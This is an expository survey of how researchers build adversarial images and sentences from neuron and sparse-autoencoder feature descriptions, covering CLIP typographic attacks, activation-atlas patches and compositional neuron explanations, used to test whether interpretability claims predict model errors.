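# Adversarial Inputs Built from Interpretations of Features in Vision and Language Models

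## What a feature interpretation claims and how an input is built from it

An adversarial input is one built to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research on such inputs is about security, but some of it uses them to check whether researchers understand the model. People who study the insides of neural networks often make claims such as "this neuron detects car wheels". If such a claim is true, and the model uses the neuron as the researcher thinks it does, the researcher should be able to design a picture or text that misleads the model in a way chosen beforehand.

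### Units, directions and latents

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. A unit is a component, such as a neuron, whose activity on a given input is a single number, called its activation.

A layer's activations form a vector in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the direction along one axis. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that features, the properties of the input that a model represents, correspond to directions, though they often found single neurons good enough in practice. The evidence is mixed on whether single neurons are more interpretable than random directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that the images that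 most activated random directions were as coherent as those that most activated single neurons. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do.

Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues described one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They could find no subtle property that the three share. The neuron detects whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites work by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model seemed to fire on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. One proposed cause is superposition, in which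 a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

To get units with one meaning each, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ with $n$ entries into a list $z$ of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much larger than $n$:

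$$z = \sigma(E h + p)$$

A decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

$$\hat{h} = D z + q$$

Training adjusts the weight matrices $E$ and $D$ and the offsets $p$ and $q$ to make this loss small:

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i|$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss has one term that penalizes bad reconstruction and another, weighted by $\lambda$, that penalizes all activity in $z$, so minimizing the loss leaves most of the $m$ components of $z$ at zero. (For their own SAEs, He and colleagues used a variant that penalizes the number of active components, regardless of their size.) Each component is called a latent. It has its own column in $D$, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and its activation is the amount of that direction that goes into the reconstruction. As with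 any other unit, someone still has to find out what a latent responds to.

### Three ways to describe a unit

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to run a large collection of images or texts through the model and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These dataset examples, as researchers call them, show what the unit does on realistic inputs, but when two things always occur together, they cannot show which one the unit detects. If every top image has a dog on a lawn, the unit may detect dogs or lawns.

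Feature visualisation gets around this by synthesising an image. The researcher starts from random noise, uses the model's derivatives to find how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Whatever appears in the picture is there because it made the unit fire more. In practice, the raw method yields an image full of high-frequency noise, so practitioners constrain the process by penalising noise, shifting and rotating the image between steps, or allowing only images that a generative model could produce. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures, but nobody can be sure whether a given detail came from the unit or from the constraint.

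A single synthesised image can also show only part of what a unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, the first image for one unit looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers optimised for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. The dataset examples supported this. They included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit, which someone relying on the description "dog heads" would not have predicted.

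Both methods need a person to look at the pictures, which is slow when a model has millions of units. Automatic labelling uses a language model instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a method in which a language model reads text samples that activate a unit and writes a description. The language model then predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the unit will respond to other samples. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Among the first five latents in one layer, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. All three descriptions read equally well, but the last was of no use for prediction.

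A more direct check is to make new inputs from the description and see whether the unit responds. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for image classifiers, using a text-to-image generator. One neuron had two candidate descriptions, both drawn from images that activated it strongly. Generated images of "curly dense coat" activated it at a rate of 0.98, and those of "small round beards" at 0.26. Across a layer of the classifier ResNet-50, descriptions from earlier labelling methods reached average rates of 45% to 58%, while those from the paper's own method reached about 86%. Some of that gain probably comes from selection, since the method sets aside neurons that don't respond selectively and discards concepts that fail the check. Even so, the figures for the earlier methods suggest that an attacker who relies on a published description will often insert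 something that doesn't activate the unit.

### How CLIP chooses a class

Many of the image attacks target CLIP, a family of models that place images and text in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the first of them on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, its embedding. Another, the text encoder, does the same for a piece of text. Training raises the cosine similarity of pairs that belong together and lowers it for mismatched pairs. For an image embedding $\mathbf{u}$ and a text embedding $\mathbf{v}$, the cosine similarity is

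$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To classify a picture, the user writes each candidate class into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", and the model picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Multiplying the similarities by a constant and applying a softmax turns them into probabilities without changing which class wins. Radford and colleagues point out that this amounts to a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates from the class names. Anything that moves the image embedding towards the embedding of the "piggy bank" sentence raises the score for that class, whether or not the picture contains a piggy bank.

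### Pixel perturbations and designed content

The best-known adversarial inputs are built without using a description of what any unit does. Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, then used an optimiser that follows the gradient of the model's error to search for the smallest pixel change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ give $f(x + r) = l$. They made a set of photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled "ostrich", although a person can hardly see any difference from the originals. The changes work because the search chooses them precisely, and random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images barely readable to people still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas the much fainter optimised changes reduced accuracy to zero.

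Such a perturbation usually looks like static to a person, though *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) includes a case in which the average of perturbations from several networks shows the shapes of frogs. The attack works equally well whether or not the attacker knows what any of the model's units do, so its success cannot support a description of what a unit does.

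To design an input from a description, the researcher first states what a unit detects, then picks content that a person can recognise and name, and only then runs the model. Running the model therefore tests a prediction that could be wrong.

### From a description to a wrong answer

The procedure has five steps.

1. Describe the unit, by any of the methods above.
2. Read the unit's weight on the outputs. For a unit in the last layer this is a number stored in the model: a positive weight raises the score of an answer and a negative one lowers it. For a unit further back the researcher has to estimate the effect, for example by ablation (removing the unit's contribution and seeing which scores change) or by forcing its activation up.
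3. Choose content that should activate the unit but does not belong to the target class. Without the second condition there is no error to observe, because a model that answers "piggy bank" to a picture of a piggy bank is right. Polysemantic units are convenient at this step, since they respond to unrelated things by definition.
4. Insert the content into an input that the model handles correctly.
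5. Measure the output.

This tests two claims at once. The detection claim is that the unit responds to the stated concept, also on inputs that nobody has tried yet. The contribution claim is that the unit's activity pushes the model towards a stated output. Sometimes the two fit together neatly. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that activates on apostrophes, and when they ablated it, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, which is what one would expect from words like "let's". (Even there the short description is a little too broad. Other latents cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", so a designer who chose "don't" might get no response from this one.)

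A feature can also respond to one concept and promote another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model feature that activates mainly on sentences about business competition but promotes the concept of war in the output, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". To test how well descriptions capture a feature's effect on the output, the researchers forced the feature's activation up, let the model write, and asked a second language model which of three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of SAE latents in Gemma-2, descriptions based on activating inputs led to the right set 49.2% of the time, and descriptions based on the words that the latent promotes did so 56.5% of the time. On the opposite test, predicting which inputs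 activate the feature, the input-based descriptions generally did better. Since most labelling pipelines use only inputs, an attacker who starts from their labels has evidence for the detection claim but much less for the contribution claim.

A worked example shows how the claims combine. All its numbers are invented, though the cast comes from a real CLIP neuron that OpenAI reported in 2021, which responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a dog, and the score of "dog" is 4.0 higher than the score of "piggy bank". A researcher believes that a certain unit detects money and finance, and reads off a weight of 0.5 on "piggy bank" and 0 on "dog". The researcher writes dollar signs across the photograph, and the unit's activation rises by 10. That adds

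$$0.5 \times 10 = 5.0$$

to the score of "piggy bank", which now leads by 1.0. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "dog" falls from about 98% to about 27%.

The second and third rows below each make one claim false. In the second, the unit does not respond to written dollar signs. In the third, it does, but the researcher has overestimated its effect, and the true weight is a tenth of the supposed one.

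| Invented case | Rise in activation | True weight on "piggy bank" | Added to the score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | piggy bank, by 1.0 |
| Detection claim false | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | dog, by 3.5 |
| Contribution claim false | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | dog, by 3.5 |

The two failures look identical from the model's answer alone, so the researcher also has to record the unit's activation during the attack. An attack can also fail when both claims are true, because the activation doesn't rise enough. In this example it has to rise by more than 8, and a rise of 6 would leave the dog ahead by 1.0.

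An attack can also succeed mainly because of units the researcher hasn't interpreted. Suppose the dollar signs raise the finance unit by only 1, which adds 0.5, while other, undescribed units add 4.5. The model still answers "piggy bank" by the same margin of 1.0, but the finance unit accounts for only a tenth of the effect. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the attack with the unit ablated. To test whether the description helped in choosing the content, the researcher can make a control attack in the same way, with content picked without the description, and compare the success rates.

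## Adversarial examples built by hand from neuron descriptions

The simplest way to carry out the five steps is by hand. A researcher looks at what activates part of a network, thinks of an everyday object that should also activate it, pastes that object into a photograph and checks the model's output. This copy-paste attack needs no optimisation, and readers can easily see what changed in the picture. Its weakness is that the researcher chooses the description, the object and the photograph, and usually publishes only a few results.

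### Objects chosen from an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, looked for weaknesses in combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They ran a million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through InceptionV1 and took the activation vector at one random position in each. An algorithm laid these vectors out on a flat map with similar ones close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature visualisation to draw a picture of each average. They also estimated how much an activation vector $h$ supports a class $c$, by multiplying it by the rate at which the class's score (its logit) changes with it:

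$$\text{attribution}_c(h) = h \cdot \nabla_h \, \text{logit}_c$$

Each cell has a picture, which suggests what the cell detects, and a list of classes it supports, which is a claim about what it contributes to the output. In every layer except the last one before the output, the list is only an approximation.

The researchers looked for an attack by comparing two similar classes. One of the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" had a picture that seemed to show a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball. The class that cell supported most was "baseball". When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the model's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top answer was "baseball".

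Comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" revealed a round, shiny, metallic shape that supported "steam locomotive" more than any other class. The model apparently used one detector for both locomotives and air tanks. A third comparison, of "frying pan" with "wok", led to a weaker attack, in which pasted noodles lowered the "frying pan" score less than the other objects had lowered the scores of their target images' original classes. Carter and colleagues thought this made sense because the noodle pictures favoured "wok" only slightly. The result slightly supports their contribution claims, which seem to indicate the size of an effect as well as its direction, but there are only three examples.

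"Activation Atlas" tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the class it was meant to disturb, and the model's answer changed to the target class in about 2 in 5 images. Choosing the best corner and size for each image raised the rate to about 1 in 2, though picking the best of several attempts makes any attack look more successful. The paper also tested patches of random noise, to make sure that the objects weren't working just by covering up the whale. The noise patches address that concern, but they can't show whether another round white object, chosen without the atlas, would have worked as well as the baseball.

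The 2 in 5 figure also covers only patches the researchers had already picked out. Carter and colleagues note that many class comparisons reveal no such patch, that some pictures in the atlas have no effect when pasted in, and that they tested only one model. So we know roughly how often a good patch works, but much less about how often an atlas picture leads to one.

### Scoring a description written in logic

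A person still has to interpret an atlas picture, but in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used a program to describe neurons as logical formulas over labelled concepts. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on the Places365 dataset to recognise scenes such as "corridor" or "viaduct". The concepts came from photographs with pixel-level labels for 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours.

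A neuron $n$ counts as firing at a pixel $x$, written $M_n(x) = 1$, when its activation there is among the highest 0.5% in the whole dataset. A concept $C$ has $C(x) = 1$ at the pixels that carry its label. The score of a description is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{\sum_x M_n(x) \wedge C(x)}{\sum_x M_n(x) \vee C(x)}$$

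Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels, a concept covers 200, and they share 40. Together they cover 100 + 200 − 40 = 260 pixels, so the score is 40/260, or about 0.15. A perfect match would score 1.

Now suppose that 90 of the concept's pixels are blue and that the neuron fires on only 5 of them. The formula "concept AND NOT blue" covers 110 pixels and shares 35 with the neuron. Its score is 35/175, or 0.20, which is higher than the plain concept's score even though the formula excludes 5 pixels where the neuron fires.

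The 0.5% threshold keeps most scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, it can't score above 0.1, even if the neuron fires only on that concept. A description that scores 0.1 may therefore be quite a good one for a neuron that responds to part of what the label covers.

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The search starts with the highest-scoring single concepts, joins each to every other concept with AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten highest-scoring formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. For neuron 483, "water" scored 0.14, "river" 0.08, "water OR river" 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16. Adding "AND NOT blue", which became the basis of an attack, therefore raised the score by about 0.01. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.13 for the same full formula.

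Across the layer, the mean score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of the longer formulas are plainly better. One neuron's single-concept label was "bullring", but its longer formulas list pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, and exclude football fields. Someone who relied on the single label would have had much too narrow an idea of what to paste in.

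Still, some rise was inevitable, because the search maximises the score and a longer formula gives it more options. OR is especially permissive. Adding a concept that doesn't overlap with the formula so far raises the score whenever the ratio of its hits to its misses is above the current score. At a score of 0.059, one hit for about every 17 misses is enough. A long list of ORs can therefore include concepts that are only loosely connected to the neuron, and an attack based on one of those will probably fail.

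To find out what kind of formulas these were, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by eye. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful ones:

- 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower".
- 28 had formulas whose words look unrelated but whose images share a visual property. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to describe a detector of vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.
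- 10 detected a special case of a concept, as with water that isn't blue.

The rails example complicates any count of polysemantic neurons. Judged by its formula alone, that neuron looks as mixed as one labelled "operating room OR castle OR bathroom", which Mu and Andreas did count as polysemantic. Telling the two apart depends on whether a person looking at the pictures notices what they have in common.

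### Four edited photographs

Mu and Andreas chose their attacks by looking at the neurons with the largest weights on a scene class and picking formulas that contained something out of place. They edited a photograph to match the formula, or in one case to stop matching it, and tested it on ResNet-18 and three other networks trained on the same data. Before each edit, all four networks predicted the same class for the photograph. The table gives their predictions after the edits.

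| Edit | Formula behind it | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water of a swimming hole made blue | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
| Igloo pasted into a corridor | martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor (no change) |
| Cradle pasted into a street | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | fire escape | street (no change) | cradle | fire escape |
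| Laundry machines pasted onto a forest path | washer OR laundromat OR viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |

All four edits worked in ResNet-18, the network whose neurons supplied the formulas. The three pasted objects are the more impressive results because the formula and the weights together predict the specific wrong class. Places365 has 365 classes, and without that prediction nobody would expect an igloo in a corridor to produce "clean room". The blue water is a weaker test because the formula implies that "swimming hole" should lose support when the water turns blue, but gives no reason to expect "grotto" in its place.

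The results for the other three networks are harder to interpret. The three pasted objects were tried on each network, and three of these nine attempts produced the intended wrong answer. In another three, the network named the pasted object or its setting ("igloo", "cradle", "laundromat"), which fairly describes something in the picture. Two answers didn't change, and one changed to "alcove". The blue water moved all three networks away from "swimming hole".

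Mu and Andreas took the agreement on blue water as a sign of bias in the shared training data, and the disagreement on the igloo as a sign of a quirk in ResNet-18. Both readings seem right. An attack that transfers is a bigger problem for people who use these models, since they can't avoid it by switching networks, but it is weaker evidence about neuron 483. AlexNet made the same mistake without having that neuron, so the error could come from something all the networks learned from the photographs, whatever neuron 483 detects. The igloo attack didn't transfer, so it is more direct evidence of something inside ResNet-18.

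A NeurIPS reviewer of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) asked how much the size and position of the pasted object matter. Mu and Andreas answered with a grid of variations for the three pasted objects. When the object was too small, the prediction usually didn't change. Otherwise, the igloo produced the intended prediction quite reliably and the cradle less so, while the laundry machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct". They left out the blue water because it has no patch to move or resize. These checks make it unlikely that the igloo worked only because of one lucky placement, but they don't show whether it would work in other corridors.

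Another NeurIPS reviewer called the examples "tantalizing" but said it wasn't clear what to make of them without large-scale measurements. How much they show depends on the claim. The igloo example alone is enough to refute the claim that a classifier's mistakes are never predictable from its individual neurons. A hand-picked case can establish that a failure exists, and it also gives some support to a neuron's description if the researcher derived the case from that description beforehand.

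Four photographs are far too few to show how often such attacks work, and Mu and Andreas don't report how many edits they tried before settling on these. If the 31% from the inspected sample holds for all 512 neurons, the layer has about 160 polysemantic ones, and nobody knows how many of those would yield an attack. Finding out would take a systematic search through the candidates, like the automated search for natural patches in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022).

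### Edited sentences

Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a model for natural language inference. Such a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They studied the 1,024 neurons in the model's last hidden layer, using 10,000 sentence pairs. The concepts were mostly simple facts about wording, such as whether the hypothesis contains a particular common word or part of speech, or how many words the two sentences share. They counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

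Mu and Andreas compared each neuron's IoU score with the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that made that neuron fire. In the image classifier the correlation was +0.31, so the model was somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated well-described neurons. In the language model it was −0.60, so the model was less accurate on such inputs. Their explanation is that no simple rule about words can settle whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that fits such a rule is probably a shortcut. This helps an attacker, because the language model is most likely to be wrong when the neurons with the most trustworthy descriptions fire.

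The paper gives four attacks.

| What the neuron detects | Edit | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" in the hypothesis | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| Couches and indoor words in the hypothesis | A hypothesis about five women around a table gains "near a couch" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
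| Sitting, eating or sleeping, mainly in the hypothesis | The premise no longer mentions that a woman is reaching into a golf hole; the hypothesis has her sitting down | contradiction → neutral | contradiction (no change) |
| "Inside" or "indoors" in the hypothesis | In the premise, two people sit in a pool instead of a station; the hypothesis has them inside | entailment → neutral | entailment (no change) |

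In the first case, the premise that three women are preparing a meal in a kitchen leaves open whether anyone else is cooking, so the new hypothesis might be true or false, and "contradiction" is wrong. The first two edits add a trigger word, and the answer should change but changes to the wrong one. The last two leave the trigger word in place and remove the grounds for the old answer, but the answer stays the same. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence, because a model that ignored the edit for any reason would also give it.

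The weights show that a single neuron can matter a great deal here. The "sitting" neuron has a weight of 0.086 on contradiction and −0.083 on entailment, so each unit of activation adds 0.169 to the lead of contradiction. For an ordinary pair in which a woman "sits in the lobby", the paper gives an activation of 30.68. That works out as

$$0.169 \times 30.68 \approx 5.2$$

which multiplies the odds of contradiction against entailment by about 180.

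This supports the contribution claim, but it doesn't show that the neuron was responsible for any of the four errors. Mu and Andreas report no activations for the edited sentences or photographs, and they didn't repeat the attacks with the neuron ablated. The paper notes that earlier work on the dataset had found "nobody" and "sleeping" to be the two words most strongly associated with contradiction. Someone with only word counts and no access to the model could therefore have thought of adding "nobody" to a hypothesis. The neuron's description may well be correct, and its high IoU of 0.465 is a good reason to think so, but the attack adds little further evidence. A good test of whether the description helped would use a neuron whose description suggests a word that the dataset's statistics don't.

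Mu and Andreas warn against relying too heavily on the formulas as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, and write that neuron-level explanations cannot "establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions". They add that a missing explanation does not prove that the model lacks the concept. The rails detector, for instance, encoded a concept that had no label.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

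Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, described neurons with phrases instead of formulas. Their system, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked, and writes a caption describing what those regions have in common. It favours captions specific to the neuron over ones that people would use for almost any neuron.

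Hernandez and colleagues compared the results with descriptions by human annotators, using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, single-concept labels scored 0.21 to 0.25, and the compositional formulas scored only 0.01 to 0.03. The formulas fit the pixels better than single labels do, but they resemble human descriptions much less. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this partly to a smaller vocabulary and partly to the length of the formulas, which makes them less precise. The human descriptions are a rough standard, because the annotators didn't agree closely with one another (0.17 to 0.27 on the same measure).

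To find neurons worth attacking, the researchers looked for ones whose captions contain two words with very different meanings. Removing these neurons from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet reduced its accuracy substantially less than removing neurons at random. One of them had a caption that mentioned animals and vehicles, and large weights on "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers pasted objects of the kinds this neuron detects into three photographs that contained neither animals nor vehicles. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the model classified the image as "amphibian".

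The change that the paper presents as a jump from a vehicle to an animal is almost certainly a change from one vehicle to another. ImageNet's full name for the class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and it contains vehicles that can travel on land and water. Frogs and newts have their own classes. Mistaking a military vehicle for an amphibious one is a small error, and a model with perfectly separate neurons for animals and vehicles could make it too. "Hermit crab" would have been a much better result, because it is an animal class. The case shows that the pasted object affected the answer, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't test the supposed mixture of animals and vehicles.

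This mistake is easy to make, and it shows how much the result of a hand-built attack depends on who judges it. To measure a success rate over many images and classes, the researcher would at least have to define in advance which answers count.

### Newer work on the formulas

Beam search discards most candidate formulas early, so it can miss the best one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed an algorithm that searches the whole space of short formulas. It computes an upper limit on the score each partial formula could still reach, and drops the partial formula if that limit is below a score another formula is guaranteed to reach. On the most complex dataset, the algorithm took about as long as the original beam search, a little over an hour and a half per neuron.

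The formula from beam search differed from the optimal one for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The differences in score were small, so beam search would be good enough if only the score mattered. In the ResNet, the optimal formulas raised the affected neurons' average score from 0.073 to 0.077.

The wording of a description matters more to someone planning an attack, because two formulas that match on every image in the dataset can give different predictions for an image the attacker wants to make. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that a ball pit in a dining room would not activate it. The dataset has no images of ball pits in dining rooms, so no data supports that prediction. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", with exactly the same score. According to this formula,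 a ball pit should activate the neuron anywhere. Pasting a ball pit into a photograph of a dining room and recording the activation would show which prediction is correct.

The fixed list of labels is a separate limitation. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user enter any concepts and have a segmentation model mark where each one appears. In principle, a researcher who suspects that a neuron detects vertical rails could add "vertical rails" to the list and see whether the score goes up. On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, formulas built from machine-made labels did about as well as those built from human labels. In the highest of five activation ranges they did slightly better, with a mean IoU of 0.079 against 0.070.

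The same experiment splits the score into two parts that matter separately for an attack. In that highest range, the machine-labelled formulas covered only about 21% of the pixels where the neuron was active, and the other 79% were responses to something the formula leaves out. The neuron reached that range on only about 14% of the pixels that the formula marks, so a person who pastes in the named object is relying on a description that is wrong for most of the pixels it marks. The attack can still work because a whole object covers many pixels and needs to activate the neuron on only some of them, but with so little overlap, success often depends on which example of the object one picks and how large one makes it.

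## Typographic attacks on CLIP measured on test images

A typographic attack, which uses only written words, is easy to repeat on many photographs because the same text can be added to each one. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, used this to measure how often such an attack leads CLIP to a chosen wrong answer. They connected the weakness to neurons that respond to a concept both as a picture and as a written word. The success rates are clear, but it is less clear whether the neurons predicted them, because some of the attack words came from looking at neurons and others from trying out class names.

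### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

In 2005, neuroscientists described a human neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP's image encoder and called them multimodal. One fires for photographs of spiders, photographs and comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

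The researchers found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined and concentrated on a mid-sized one, RN50x4. They studied its neurons using feature visualisation and dataset examples, and also turned English words into images to see which words activated each neuron most. This gives an attacker a list of words to try. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%.

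"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines more than the top examples for a few neurons. One test used about 650 hand-sorted images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees. At the highest activations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron also fired, more weakly, for people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. This is good evidence that the neuron detects Trump-related images, but it also shows that a short description can fit the strong activations and miss part of what causes the weaker ones.

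OpenAI reported that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no "San Francisco" neuron and suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons. An attacker who examines neurons one at a time could therefore miss words that would fool the model.

### From dollar signs to "piggy bank"

To see what the neurons contribute to an answer, Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on their activations. It gives class $c$ the score

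$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{c,i}$ is the neuron's weight on the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. They made the classifier sparse, which means that training pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes kept only three neurons, few enough for a person to read. A neuron for string instruments, for instance, supported "violin", "cello" and "banjo". The classifier was poor by modern standards, with the right class among its top five answers for 56.4% of images, but it is surprising that three neurons per class can do even that.

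The finance neuron from the earlier worked example responds to the written words "price" and "cheap" as well as to piggy banks and dollar signs. When OpenAI researchers wrote dollar signs on a photograph of a dog, the model classified the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI described the attack as causing this error by forcing the finance neuron to fire, but the researchers don't report repeating the attack with the neuron ablated.

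The researchers tested some of their emotion neurons directly. They worked out which neurons should support a phrase such as "I feel bored", then artificially raised the activation of the most important one while the model processed a blank image, and the emotion word's score went up. This is direct evidence of what those neurons contribute, but not of what the finance neuron contributes.

### Success rates on 1,000 images

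The first attacks were handwritten labels on household objects, such as an apple. To measure the success rate, Goh and colleagues wrote the attack text in one font at the same eight positions on 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. Before the attack, the classifier labeled 74.2% of the images correctly. An attack succeeded only if the classifier's top answer became the intended class, and images already classified that way didn't count.

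| Text on the image | Intended class | Where the text came from | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | neuron inspection | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | search over class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | neuron inspection | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | neuron inspection | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates are high for a target that is one of a thousand classes. The strict definition of success may also understate the effect, because ImageNet has several classes of shark and of domestic cat. If adding "meow" to a photograph made CLIP label it a Persian cat, the attack would count as a failure.

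One published example suggests that a written word can raise the probability of related classes as well as its own. With "pizza" written eight times over an image of a chihuahua, the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7%. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" also appeared among the top answers, though none was above 2% and none of those words was written on the image. A neuron that responds to food in general would explain this, but a single image is weak evidence for it.

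The classifier under attack can't have been the one with three neurons per class, because it was right 74.2% of the time, while the three-neuron version had the right class in its top five for only 56.4% of images. The weights that a person can read therefore belong to a simpler substitute for the full classifier, which can use many more neurons.

### Where the attack words came from

The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. They found the other six of the nine attacks, "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library", by a brute-force search through the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks by themselves. This search required no knowledge of any neuron, only a suspicion that CLIP reads the text in a picture and a list of its possible answers.

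The article's contribution notes suggest that the general idea also came from the model's behaviour. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read. After the group discovered that CLIP used text to classify images, he proposed typographic attacks as a research direction. Chelsea Voss then tested them and afterwards studied how the neurons respond to dictionary words. The notes leave out how the group made its discovery, so neurons may have played some part in it. Still, this history doesn't fully support the claim that the neurons predicted typographic attacks in general.

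The researchers did use the neurons to find particular strings that aren't class names. How impressive that is depends on the string. "Trash" is close to a synonym for what goes into a waste container, and anyone who knew that CLIP responds to written words might have tried it. "Meow" obviously suggests a cat, but not a Siamese one. If the researchers used the weights to predict the breed beforehand, it was a good prediction. It was much less impressive if they tried "meow" first and then noted which breed CLIP chose. The dollar signs are the least obvious of the three strings, and they had the lowest success rate.

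A proper comparison would keep the target class fixed. For "piggy bank", one could compare the dollar signs with random strings and with words that people guess without seeing the neuron, such as "savings" or "coins". It would also help to know how many strings looked promising from the neurons and then failed, but Goh and colleagues report neither this number nor such a comparison.

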